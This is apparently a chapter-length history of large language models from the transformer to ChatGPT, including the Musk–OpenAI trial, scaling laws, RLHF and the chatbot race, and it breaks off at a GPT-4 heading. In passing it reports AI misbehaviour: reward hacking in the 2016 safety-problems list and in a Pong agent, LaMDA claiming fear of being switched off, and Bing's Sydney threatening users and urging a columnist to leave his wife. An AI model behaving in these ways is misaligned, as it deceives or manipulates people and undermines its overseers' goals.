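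The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. Musk testified for three days and told the jury that "it's not OK to steal a charity". His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos. Brockman disclosed that his stake was worth about $30 billion. Altman said that the founders had never wanted one person to control AGI and that Musk had abandoned them. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's $38 million came with no conditions, that he had wanted a for-profit company himself as long as he ran it, and that he was suing to hurt a competitor of xAI, the AI company he started in 2023. Musk's emails support the claim that he wanted a for-profit company under his control, but his willingness to break a promise in 2017 doesn't show that the other founders never made one.

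Musk asked the court to make the defendants pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's charity, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the for-profit structure. First he had to show that he had sued in time. The law gave him three years from when he knew, or should have known, of the alleged breach, so his suit was too late if that was before August 5, 2021. OpenAI pointed out that it had created the for-profit in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least he did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the profit caps, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

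On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Because the jurors stopped at the question of timing, they did not decide whether OpenAI's founders had broken their promises. Both sides nevertheless claimed more than the jury had decided. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the jury had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts", and Musk wrote that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, not whether they had (The Decoder, 2026). Musk said he would appeal. The judge suggested that this would be difficult, because whether the time limit had run out was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer (Goldman,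 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

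## The transformer and the decision to build larger language models, 2017–2022

In 2016 Google began replacing the statistical system behind Google Translate with a recurrent neural network. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary of it as a list of numbers. It calculates each new summary from the previous one, so it cannot process all the words at once, which leaves much of a graphics chip's parallel capacity idle. Training Google's first version to translate English into French took about six days on 96 chips.

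The remedy was attention, a technique that Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal had added to recurrent translators in 2014. It let the translator draw on individual words of the original as it wrote, so one summary no longer had to hold the whole sentence. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015) reported that one form of attention gained 5 points on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that scores a translation by the words and phrases it shares with human ones. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which kept attention and dropped the recurrent network altogether. Jakob Uszkoreit of Google, one of the paper's eight authors, had proposed the change.

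### One step of attention

A transformer holds a list of numbers for every word. At each step it multiplies that list by three sets of learned weights to get three new lists, which Vaswani and his colleagues named the query, the key and the value. The match between one word's query and another word's key determines how much of the other word's value flows into the first. For all the words together, the formula is

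Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, one row for each word, and d is the length of a key. QKᵀ multiplies every query by every key to give a score for each pair of words. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1.

Take the two words "river bank", and suppose that the query for "bank" is (1, 2, 0, 1). The numbers here are invented.

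| Word | Key | Query × key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (2, 1, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.73 | (4, 0) |
| bank | (0, 1, 3, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.27 | (1, 2) |

The score for "river" is 1×2 + 2×1 + 0×1 + 1×0 = 4. After the division, softmax gives it a weight of e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / 10.11 = 0.73. The result for "bank" is then

0.73 × (4, 0) + 0.27 × (1, 2) = (3.19, 0.54).

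If the first number in a value represented water and the second represented money, "bank" would have started out more associated with money and ended up much more associated with water. (The numbers in a real network seldom have such clear meanings.) The network adds this result to what it already held for "bank", passes the sum through a small ordinary network, and repeats the process in the next layer with different weights.

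Training suffers without the division by √d. In the standard version of 2017, each key had 64 numbers, and a sum of 64 products can easily be large. Softmax would then give nearly all the weight to one word, where its slope is almost zero, so back-propagation would provide little information about how to adjust the model.

Each layer also runs several of these calculations in parallel, eight in the standard version, so that one can connect a pronoun to its noun while another connects a verb to its object. With only one, the score fell by 0.9 points. Attention by itself ignores word order and would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same sentence, so the network adds a pattern of numbers to each word to mark its position.

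### Why the design suited graphics chips

The calculation for "bank" doesn't depend on the result for "river", so a chip can do both at once. For a 50-word sentence, a recurrent layer needs 50 steps in sequence, while an attention layer needs a fixed number regardless of sentence length. Attention also takes less arithmetic for sentences of ordinary length. With 512 numbers per word, it takes on the order of 50 × 50 × 512 = 1.3 million operations, against 50 × 512 × 512 = 13.1 million for a recurrent layer. Beyond 512 words, attention takes more arithmetic than recurrence, because the number of word pairs grows with the square of the length.

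Distance between words also matters much less in a transformer. In a recurrent network, information from the first word must be preserved through 49 updates of the summary to reach the fiftieth, while attention connects the two words directly. A transformer can therefore match "were" to "letters" across several other words, which IBM's trigram models could not do.

The transformer also lets a language model make all its predictions for a training passage in one pass. The training program blocks each word from using later ones by setting the scores for later words to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. The network can then predict the second word from the first, the third from the first two, and so on to the end of the passage. GPT-3 later made 2,048 such predictions at a time.

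The larger of Google's two transformers had 213 million parameters and trained for three and a half days on one machine with eight Nvidia chips. It scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation. The best earlier result, 26.4, came from several networks combined and took more than three times as much computation to train. The smaller transformer also beat every earlier result after twelve hours of training.

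Vaswani and colleagues planned to try the design on images, audio and video, and wrote nothing about general intelligence. They published their code with the paper, so Google's competitors could use the transformer as soon as Google could. All eight authors had left the company by 2023.

### GPT-1 and BERT

Alec Radford at OpenAI already had a reason to want a better network for predicting text. In 2017 he had trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, and found that one of its units tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. The network had learned to do this without labels, because it helped predict the text.

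In June 2018, Radford and three colleagues, including Ilya Sutskever, applied the same idea to a transformer. Their model, GPT-1 (for "generative pre-training"), had 117 million parameters. They trained it on about 7,000 unpublished books, then briefly on labeled examples for each of twelve language tests, and it set records on nine.

Google responded with BERT in October. Jacob Devlin and his colleagues hid 15 percent of the tokens in a text and trained the network to fill them in from the words on both sides. Seeing both sides helps in understanding a complete sentence, and BERT scored 80.5 on a set of tests where GPT-1 had scored 72.8. A year later, Google was using BERT on about one in ten English searches in the United States.

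BERT is poorly suited to generating text, though, because it relies on the words on both sides of a gap, and new text has no words to the right yet. This hardly mattered to Google, which needed to interpret search queries. OpenAI kept training its model to predict text from left to right and made it bigger. That approach did worse on the tests of 2018 but turned out to be more useful, because a model that continues text can attempt any task that someone can put in writing, without new training for each one.

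| Model | Date | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 117 million | About 7,000 books |
| BERT (larger version) | October 2018 | 340 million | 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 8 million web pages |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens from the web, books and Wikipedia |

To train GPT-2, OpenAI needed a large amount of reasonably good text and did not want to pay people to select it. It used web pages linked from Reddit, provided the link had earned at least three points from other users. OpenAI then tested the single model on tasks including translation, summarization and question answering, without training it for any of them. When the team put "TL;DR:" (too long; didn't read) after an article, GPT-2 wrote a summary, because summaries tend to follow those letters online. The summaries were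 barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article, but larger versions of the model scored higher across the tasks.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, but published only a small version with 124 million parameters. It withheld the full model because people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam. The announcement included a fluent news story, generated by the model, about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The team had chosen it from ten attempts.

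Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built a text generator too dangerous to release. Many researchers were annoyed. Anima Anandkumar, of Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear while preventing other scientists from reproducing its results. Critics also complained that withholding the model would achieve little because the method was public. That August, two graduate students from Brown University released their own model of the same size, built with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

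OpenAI published larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then a Cornell group had found that readers rated the model's fake news stories an average of 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. The critics were right that GPT-2 was not very dangerous. But OpenAI had said at the start that it was unsure and was experimenting with how to publish, and the nine-month delay did other researchers fairly little harm.

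The decision had a more lasting effect on the next model, GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only as a paid service without publishing its weights. Its stated reasons included that it could cut off customers who misused the service and that the income would pay for research. Both reasons were sensible, but together they made it impossible for outsiders to tell how much of the secrecy was for safety and how much was to protect a product.

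### The scaling law of 2020

A model a hundred times larger than GPT-2 would cost millions of dollars to train, and nobody could be sure it would be better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave OpenAI a way to estimate the result beforehand. They trained transformers with anything from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and measured each model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token). When a model had plenty of data, its loss followed a simple formula:

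L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only store the vocabulary and word positions. Multiplying N by ten multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.076), or 0.84, a drop of about 16 percent. Doubling N cuts the loss by about 5 percent.

For a model of GPT-2's size, with 1.5 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of about 2.30. For one with 175 billion it gives 1.60. Since loss is a negative logarithm, these figures correspond to typical probabilities of e^(−2.30) = 0.10 and e^(−1.60) = 0.20 for the correct token. A model more than a hundred times larger would, in this sense, give the right answer twice the probability. (The calculation assumes unlimited text of the kind they tested on, which GPT-3 did not have.)

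Other choices in the design made little difference. Changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. A laboratory that wanted a better model could therefore buy more chips instead of waiting for someone to have a better idea.

This made the law a good argument for spending. When Sutskever estimated in 2017 that OpenAI would have to increase its spending exponentially, he had no curve to show how much the money would improve its models. With the law, OpenAI could train a series of small models cheaply, plot their losses on logarithmic axes, and extend the straight line to predict a larger model's loss before paying to train it. According to the statement of contributions in the GPT-3 paper, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish predicted that a giant model would keep improving, and used the law to help choose its size and the amount of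 training data. Microsoft's first $1 billion came six months before the law appeared, so the law is a better explanation of how OpenAI used the money than of why Microsoft offered it.

The same formula could have supported an argument against spending, since halving the loss through size alone takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. Kaplan and colleagues also wrote that the trend must flatten out eventually. The formula does not show what a model with a lower loss will be able to do, let alone what anyone will pay for it. OpenAI had to bet that small improvements in prediction would add up to abilities that people wanted.

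### GPT-3

By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training GPT-3 took

6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

Training GPT-3 took nearly 14,000 times as much computation as training Google's larger transformer of 2017, a translation model. The eight-chip machine that trained the translation model would have needed about 130 years to train GPT-3. OpenAI used a cluster that Microsoft had built for it, and outside estimates put the cost of the computing at around $5 million.

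OpenAI had meant to remove test questions from the training text, but a bug left some of them in. The team wrote that training the model again was too expensive, so they instead checked how much the leaked questions had affected each score.

The paper's main finding was that GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its input, with no change to its weights. Given "sheep → mouton, horse → cheval, cow →", it continued with "vache". Smaller models could do this too, but much less well. GPT-3 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly when given worked examples, while a version with 13 billion parameters got about half right. Readers who tried to tell its short news articles from human ones were right 52 percent of the time, close to chance.

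The scaling law did not predict the arithmetic result. Loss fell smoothly as models grew, but the ability to add went from unreliable to nearly perfect between one model size and the next. People who wanted to build larger models could hope for more such jumps, while those who worried about larger models could point out that nobody had predicted this one.

### Chinchilla's correction

The 2020 law also came with advice on dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more text. A laboratory with ten times the compute was supposed to make its model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, connects this advice with the size of GPT-3. Other laboratories followed with even larger models. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and a model from Microsoft and Nvidia had 530 billion, but both were trained on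 about 300 billion tokens or slightly fewer, as GPT-3 had been.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to check the advice. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), they concluded that it was wrong and that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. In one set of experiments, they fixed the compute at nine different levels and trained models of various sizes at each. At each level, the loss fell and then rose as model size increased, because very small models had too little capacity and very large ones used up the compute before training on enough tokens. The model size with the lowest loss was the best for that amount of compute.

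They also fitted a formula with a separate term for each kind of shortage:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is never completely predictable. With their published constants, which put E at 1.69, the formula gives these figures:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total with E |
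|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Gopher had 105 billion more parameters than GPT-3, but they brought almost no improvement. To test the prediction, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on almost every task tested, including by more than 7 points on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from many subjects. It also needed much less compute to run.

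Part of the earlier error came from how Kaplan's group scheduled training. Training programs usually make large corrections to a network's weights at first and then shrink them on a schedule that fits the planned length of the run. The group used the same schedule for every model and took some measurements partway through, when the corrections were still large and the loss was higher than it would have been in a run planned to end at that point. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that this distorted the comparison in favor of larger models. Many of the 2020 models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

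DeepMind's correction also had flaws. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to reproduce the formula, found that its constants fitted the data poorly and that its margins of error were implausibly narrow. A new fit still agreed with the main result.

Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3. By that rule, OpenAI could have spent the same compute on a model of about 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. A larger budget still produced a lower loss, so the correction didn't weaken the case for spending, but it made text as scarce as chips. Companies with many customers later trained small models on far more text than the rule recommends, because a small model costs less each time someone uses it.

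### The loss record of November 2026

For several years outsiders could not check whether the trend had continued, because the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their losses. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released the figures for the company's models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he argued that most of what people call AI techniques are ways of harnessing one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. He wanted developers to adopt loss as a shared measure of progress that could support common safety limits.

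In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. All the models were tested on code from OpenAI's own programs that was not in the models' training data. They found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability of the correct token rises by about 2 percent in a year at the earlier rate and by about 17 percent at the later rate.

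The slow years account for part of that ratio. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. Greg Brockman had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw's argument seems to be a good explanation of at least some of the break, and it fits the individual models. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and the improvement began with GPT-5.3. Over the whole period, loss fell by an average of roughly 0.05 a year, so the recent rate is closer to three times the average than to seven.

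The chart doesn't show whether the 2020 scaling law still holds, because it plots loss against dates. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Under a power law, each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last, so a steeper fall means that OpenAI used much more compute, found better methods, or did both. The measurements are also somewhat uncertain, because the test sample was small and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the figures.

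Kaplan, who led the 2020 research and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, replied with his own company's curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but warned that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Loss reflected nearly all of a model's capability when OpenAI decided to build GPT-3, but now reflects perhaps half.

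### "Stochastic Parrots" and Timnit Gebru's exit from Google

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" is the best-known objection to ever larger models. Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, and several of her Google colleagues wrote the paper in the fall of 2020, the year GPT-3 was released. They wrote it with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Bender's student Angelina McMillan-Major.

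"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) argued that the energy used in training did most harm to people who would get little benefit from the models. It also objected to the training text. OpenAI had relied on Reddit users to choose GPT-2's web pages, and had used those pages as a standard of quality when it filtered text for GPT-3. In one survey, about two-thirds of American Reddit users were men and 64 percent were under 30. The paper warned that models trained on a collection too large to document would reproduce prejudices that nobody had checked for. It used the term "stochastic parrot" for a language model because, it argued, such a model joins pieces of text by probability "without any reference to meaning", while readers supply the meaning themselves and mistake fluency for understanding. It recommended spending more on choosing and documenting data, and weighing the costs of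 a large model before building it.

In November, Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees. She replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said, and wrote that if Google did not meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. On December 2 the company told her that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says that Google fired her, which seems closer to what happened, since she had raised the possibility of leaving but had not resigned.

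Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said that reviewers had received the paper one day before its deadline instead of two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Colleagues answered that Google often approved papers at short notice. Dean had a point about energy use. The paper cited an estimate of 284 tons of carbon dioxide for one method of designing a transformer, and Google engineers later calculated that the company's actual emissions from that work had been 88 times lower. But reviewers normally ask for such mistakes to be corrected, so this one hardly explains the order to withdraw the paper.

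More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologized for the episode's effect on employees' trust but did not say that the company had been wrong to let Gebru go. In February 2021 Google also dismissed Mitchell, saying that she had moved confidential files out of its systems. The paper appeared at a conference in March, and the dispute made it far better known than it would otherwise have been.

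"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that large language models were oversold because they did not understand anything, and harmful partly for that reason. The first claim has proved a poor guide to what such models could do, since their successors solve very difficult mathematical problems. The paper's concerns about data do not depend on that claim, because capable models can learn prejudices too. Researchers at other companies also learned that it was risky to publish criticism of their employer's main product.

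### The founding of Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, had overseen GPT-2 and GPT-3. He thought Kaplan's curve was right, and it worried him. He left at the end of 2020, and about a dozen colleagues left with him or soon after, including his sister Daniela Amodei, who ran safety and policy, and Jack Clark, who had helped defend the staged release of GPT-2. Kaplan, McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, who had written the scaling law paper with six others, were among the founders of Anthropic in 2021.

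Amodei later said that the group that left OpenAI believed models would keep improving with more compute, with no visible limit, and that scale alone would not give them good values, so somebody had to work on safety at the same time. He has denied that the Microsoft deal drove them out, and has said that it is unproductive to argue with somebody else's vision for a company when you could build your own. They left partly over whether they trusted OpenAI's leaders to handle the technology they expected to build. OpenAI announced the departure politely and said the group's new project would probably focus less on products and more on research.

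Jaan Tallinn, who had earlier invested in DeepMind, led Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million in May 2021. A year later the company raised another $580 million, most of it from Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which later collapsed.

Some of OpenAI's best researchers had started Anthropic because they had doubts about OpenAI, much as Musk and Altman had started OpenAI because they distrusted DeepMind. Critics who shared the Anthropic founders' fears objected that the new company added a competitor to a race its founders considered dangerous. Anthropic answered that the most serious problems appear only in the most capable models, so a safety laboratory has to build such models or depend on companies that do. It also hoped that other developers would copy its precautions.

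The answer is partly persuasive, because researchers cannot test a large model's behavior on a small one, and the founders would otherwise probably have gone on building larger models at OpenAI. But it requires a safety laboratory to spend as much as its rivals and to raise the money from investors who expect a return. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on a document in which Anthropic sought up to $5 billion and told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone else to catch up.

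## ChatGPT and the race to release chatbots, 2022–2023

In June 2016, while Dario Amodei was still at Google Brain, he and five other researchers tried to turn the fear of misbehaving machines into problems that an engineer could start work on. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, left out superintelligence because they thought extreme scenarios led to needless speculation. They wrote about a robot that cleans an office, and about five ways it could go wrong:

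- It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to finish (side effects).
- It gets its reward for seeing no mess by disabling its own vision (reward hacking).
- It throws away a phone along with the candy wrappers, because nobody has time to judge every object for it (the problem of oversight).
- It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration).
- It takes habits that were safe in an office into a factory, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

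The first two are versions of Norbert Wiener's bottle factory, whose owner was ruined because the factory ran exactly as he had asked. Four of the six authors later played a large part in developing the chatbots of 2022. Amodei and Chris Olah co-founded Anthropic, John Schulman led the work on ChatGPT at OpenAI, and Paul Christiano did the most to develop the training method that both companies used.

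### Teaching a backflip by comparison

Christiano joined OpenAI and took up the oversight problem. If a reward is hard to write as a formula, a person can judge the behavior instead, but reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than anyone can supply. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) solved this by training a second network to predict the person's judgements. The paper was a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, and Shane Legg was a co-author.

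Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better clip in each pair. One network learned to predict these choices, and a second network learned to act, using the predictions as its reward. People judged less than 1 percent of what the second network did. With 700 comparisons, it did nearly as well on eight robotics tasks as a network trained on the true score. On Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons, the results were mixed. The second network never got past the first level of Q*bert, but it beat ordinary reinforcement learning in the racing game Enduro because the contractors gave it credit for getting closer to the cars ahead.

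The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour. They could easily recognize a good backflip but did not know how to write a formula for one. An Atari game required about five hours of judging, which would cost $36 at the American minimum wage, and about $25 of computing.

They found a serious problem with collecting all the comparisons at the start. The acting network sometimes exploited gaps in what the predictor had learned. In Pong, it learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies went on endlessly. People therefore had to keep judging its behavior as it changed.

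### InstructGPT's three steps

OpenAI next tried the method on language models, first to improve summaries and then to improve GPT-3, which often failed to do what users asked. When researchers asked GPT-3 what a list in a piece of code was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options and did not pick one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors.

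1. The contractors wrote good answers to requests, some of which they made up and some of which came from OpenAI's customers. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 requests.
2. For another 33,000 requests, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a network with 6 billion parameters that gives any answer a score.
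3. The language model answered 31,000 more requests, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to earn higher scores. A penalty kept it from drifting far from the model of step one, since it might otherwise have found odd answers that the reward model overrated.

The reward model learns from pairs of answers. For each pair, its loss is

loss = −ln σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

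Here r₁ is the score of the answer the contractor preferred and r₂ the score of the other. The function σ turns the difference between them into a probability. Suppose the scores are 2.5 and 1.5, so the difference is 1. Then

σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.731, and the loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313.

The reward model gave the contractor's choice a 73.1 percent probability. If the contractor had chosen the other answer, the difference in scores would have been −1, the probability 26.9 percent and the loss 1.313, and training would have pushed the two scores much harder in the opposite direction. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 such pairs, and the team averaged the loss over all of them. By coincidence, two contractors also agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time.

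### A small model beats GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on requests from customers whose data they had not used in training. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred an InstructGPT model of the same size as GPT-3 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully written introduction with examples. In tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only information from the source, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information in 21 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

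The small model was better at doing what people asked, and for OpenAI's customers that mattered more than a hundredfold increase in size. It did not necessarily know more, and on a benchmark of truthfulness it did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of its own size. The extra training took less than 2 percent of the computation that GPT-3 had needed. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the time being, more of this training was a better investment than a larger model.

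The InstructGPT paper acknowledged several limits. The human feedback came from a few dozen mostly English-speaking contractors in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed instructions that OpenAI's researchers had written. InstructGPT also obeyed harmful requests in most cases. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

### Google keeps LaMDA to itself

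Google had a fluent chatbot before OpenAI did. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started it as a side project called Meena. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, joined him, and they renamed it LaMDA. According to *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Fox Business, the two asked their managers to give outside researchers access and later to release a public demo. The managers refused, at least once saying that the program did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. They remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had withdrawn in 2016 after users got it to praise Hitler. Current and former employees said that executives also feared for Google's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022.

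Both motives were probably real. Google worked on the safety problem, and *LaMDA* (2022), the company's paper on the system, reports that people labeled 48,348 utterances and judged about one in seven unsafe. But Google had reason to hold the chatbot back even if it did not care about safety, because it had much to lose from an embarrassing chatbot and little to gain from changing how people search. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, personally asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay but did not promise a release. They left in late 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.

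In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing LaMDA, told The Washington Post that it was sentient. *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient* (Prater, 2022) reported that he compared it to a young child who happened to know physics. In the transcripts he published, LaMDA wrote that it was a person and was afraid of being turned off. According to *LaMDA Comes Alive*, he had also hired a lawyer to defend LaMDA's right to exist and had spoken to a member of the House Judiciary Committee. Google answered that there was no evidence of sentience and "lots of evidence against it". The company placed him on leave for breaching confidentiality and later fired him.

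Kahn (2022) wrote in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* that AI researchers agreed Lemoine was wrong. The transcripts were poor evidence of sentience. A model trained on human conversation will write that it fears death if the conversation leads that way, whether or not it feels anything. Joseph Weizenbaum had watched people confide in ELIZA in the 1960s, and LaMDA was far more convincing.

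Lemoine said that Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May 2022 conference, but decided against it once his conclusions began causing controversy inside the company. This is his own account, and Google had already refused a release several times before that controversy. In August, Google let a limited number of people try a few narrow demonstrations of LaMDA.

### Claude, finished and withheld

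Anthropic finished training its first chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022. The company had about 50 employees and could have used the fame and the money. Amodei kept Claude for internal safety testing because he feared that a release would start a race to build bigger and more dangerous systems. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he told Perrigo in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile, but he added that it was not clear-cut. He compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people do better if both cooperate, but each has a reason to betray the other. In 2026 he called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

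Anthropic's delay gained about three months but could not prevent a race, because at least two other companies had similar models and Anthropic had no agreement with either. The delay may even have hurried OpenAI. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had heard Anthropic was building a chatbot and did not want to come second.

### Why OpenAI went ahead

In the fall of 2022, Sam Altman and his colleagues at OpenAI shelved the chatbot to work on assistants for particular fields. Greg Brockman told Forbes that nobody there was "that enamored" of the chatbot, and the specialized assistants did not catch on among the staff either (Forbes, quoted in Willison 2025). About one in ten early testers of the chatbot, however, used it every day, and two start-up founders talked to it for 12 to 16 hours at a time. The Verge (2024) reported that in mid-November Schulman made the final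 call to release it by the end of the month, and the team canceled its Thanksgiving plans.

In its November 30 announcement, OpenAI (2022) said it was releasing ChatGPT to get users' feedback on the system's strengths and weaknesses, and because it believed in releasing improved systems step by step, using what it learned from each in the next. The second reason is somewhat credible because OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, a much stronger model, that August. OpenAI may also have wanted to be ahead of Anthropic.

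ChatGPT relied mostly on existing work. Its underlying model, from the GPT-3.5 series, had finished training in early 2022. OpenAI then used the InstructGPT method, with the main change that contractors wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. It released ChatGPT on a free web page where anyone could type a question, whereas its earlier models had mostly served programmers. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that ChatGPT could write convincing nonsense, partly because the reinforcement learning had no source of truth, only a prediction of what people would prefer. It also said that ChatGPT was too wordy because the contractors had tended to prefer longer answers.

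Many OpenAI employees, including some who worked on safety, did not know that ChatGPT had launched. Others had bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to reporting quoted by Willison (2023). It had a million users within five days. UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting a total of 1.2 billion weekly users (*DevDay 2026 Recap*).

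### "Code red" and a chatbot in love

Google's managers declared a "Code Red" in December 2022. The newspaper report *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* describes how Google, which had published the transformer with its code, made it harder to get approval for papers on language models. Google also lowered its standards for releasing its own chatbot, Bard, which it announced on February 6, 2023. The next day Microsoft, which had put another $10 billion into OpenAI in January, presented a chatbot for its search engine Bing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance". An advertisement for Bard contained a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

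Bing's chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4. Within days of its launch, users were publishing conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. In the best-known conversation, which lasted two hours, it told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft called the product a work in progress and limited chats, at first to five exchanges, because the strangest replies tended to come late in long conversations.

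Pichai had meanwhile reminded Google's staff that some of its most successful products were not the first to market and had earned users' trust over time. Microsoft's trouble with Sydney gave this argument some support, as it was just the kind of embarrassment Google had feared. But the episode did Microsoft no lasting harm, so it gave other companies little reason to wait.

### GPT-4

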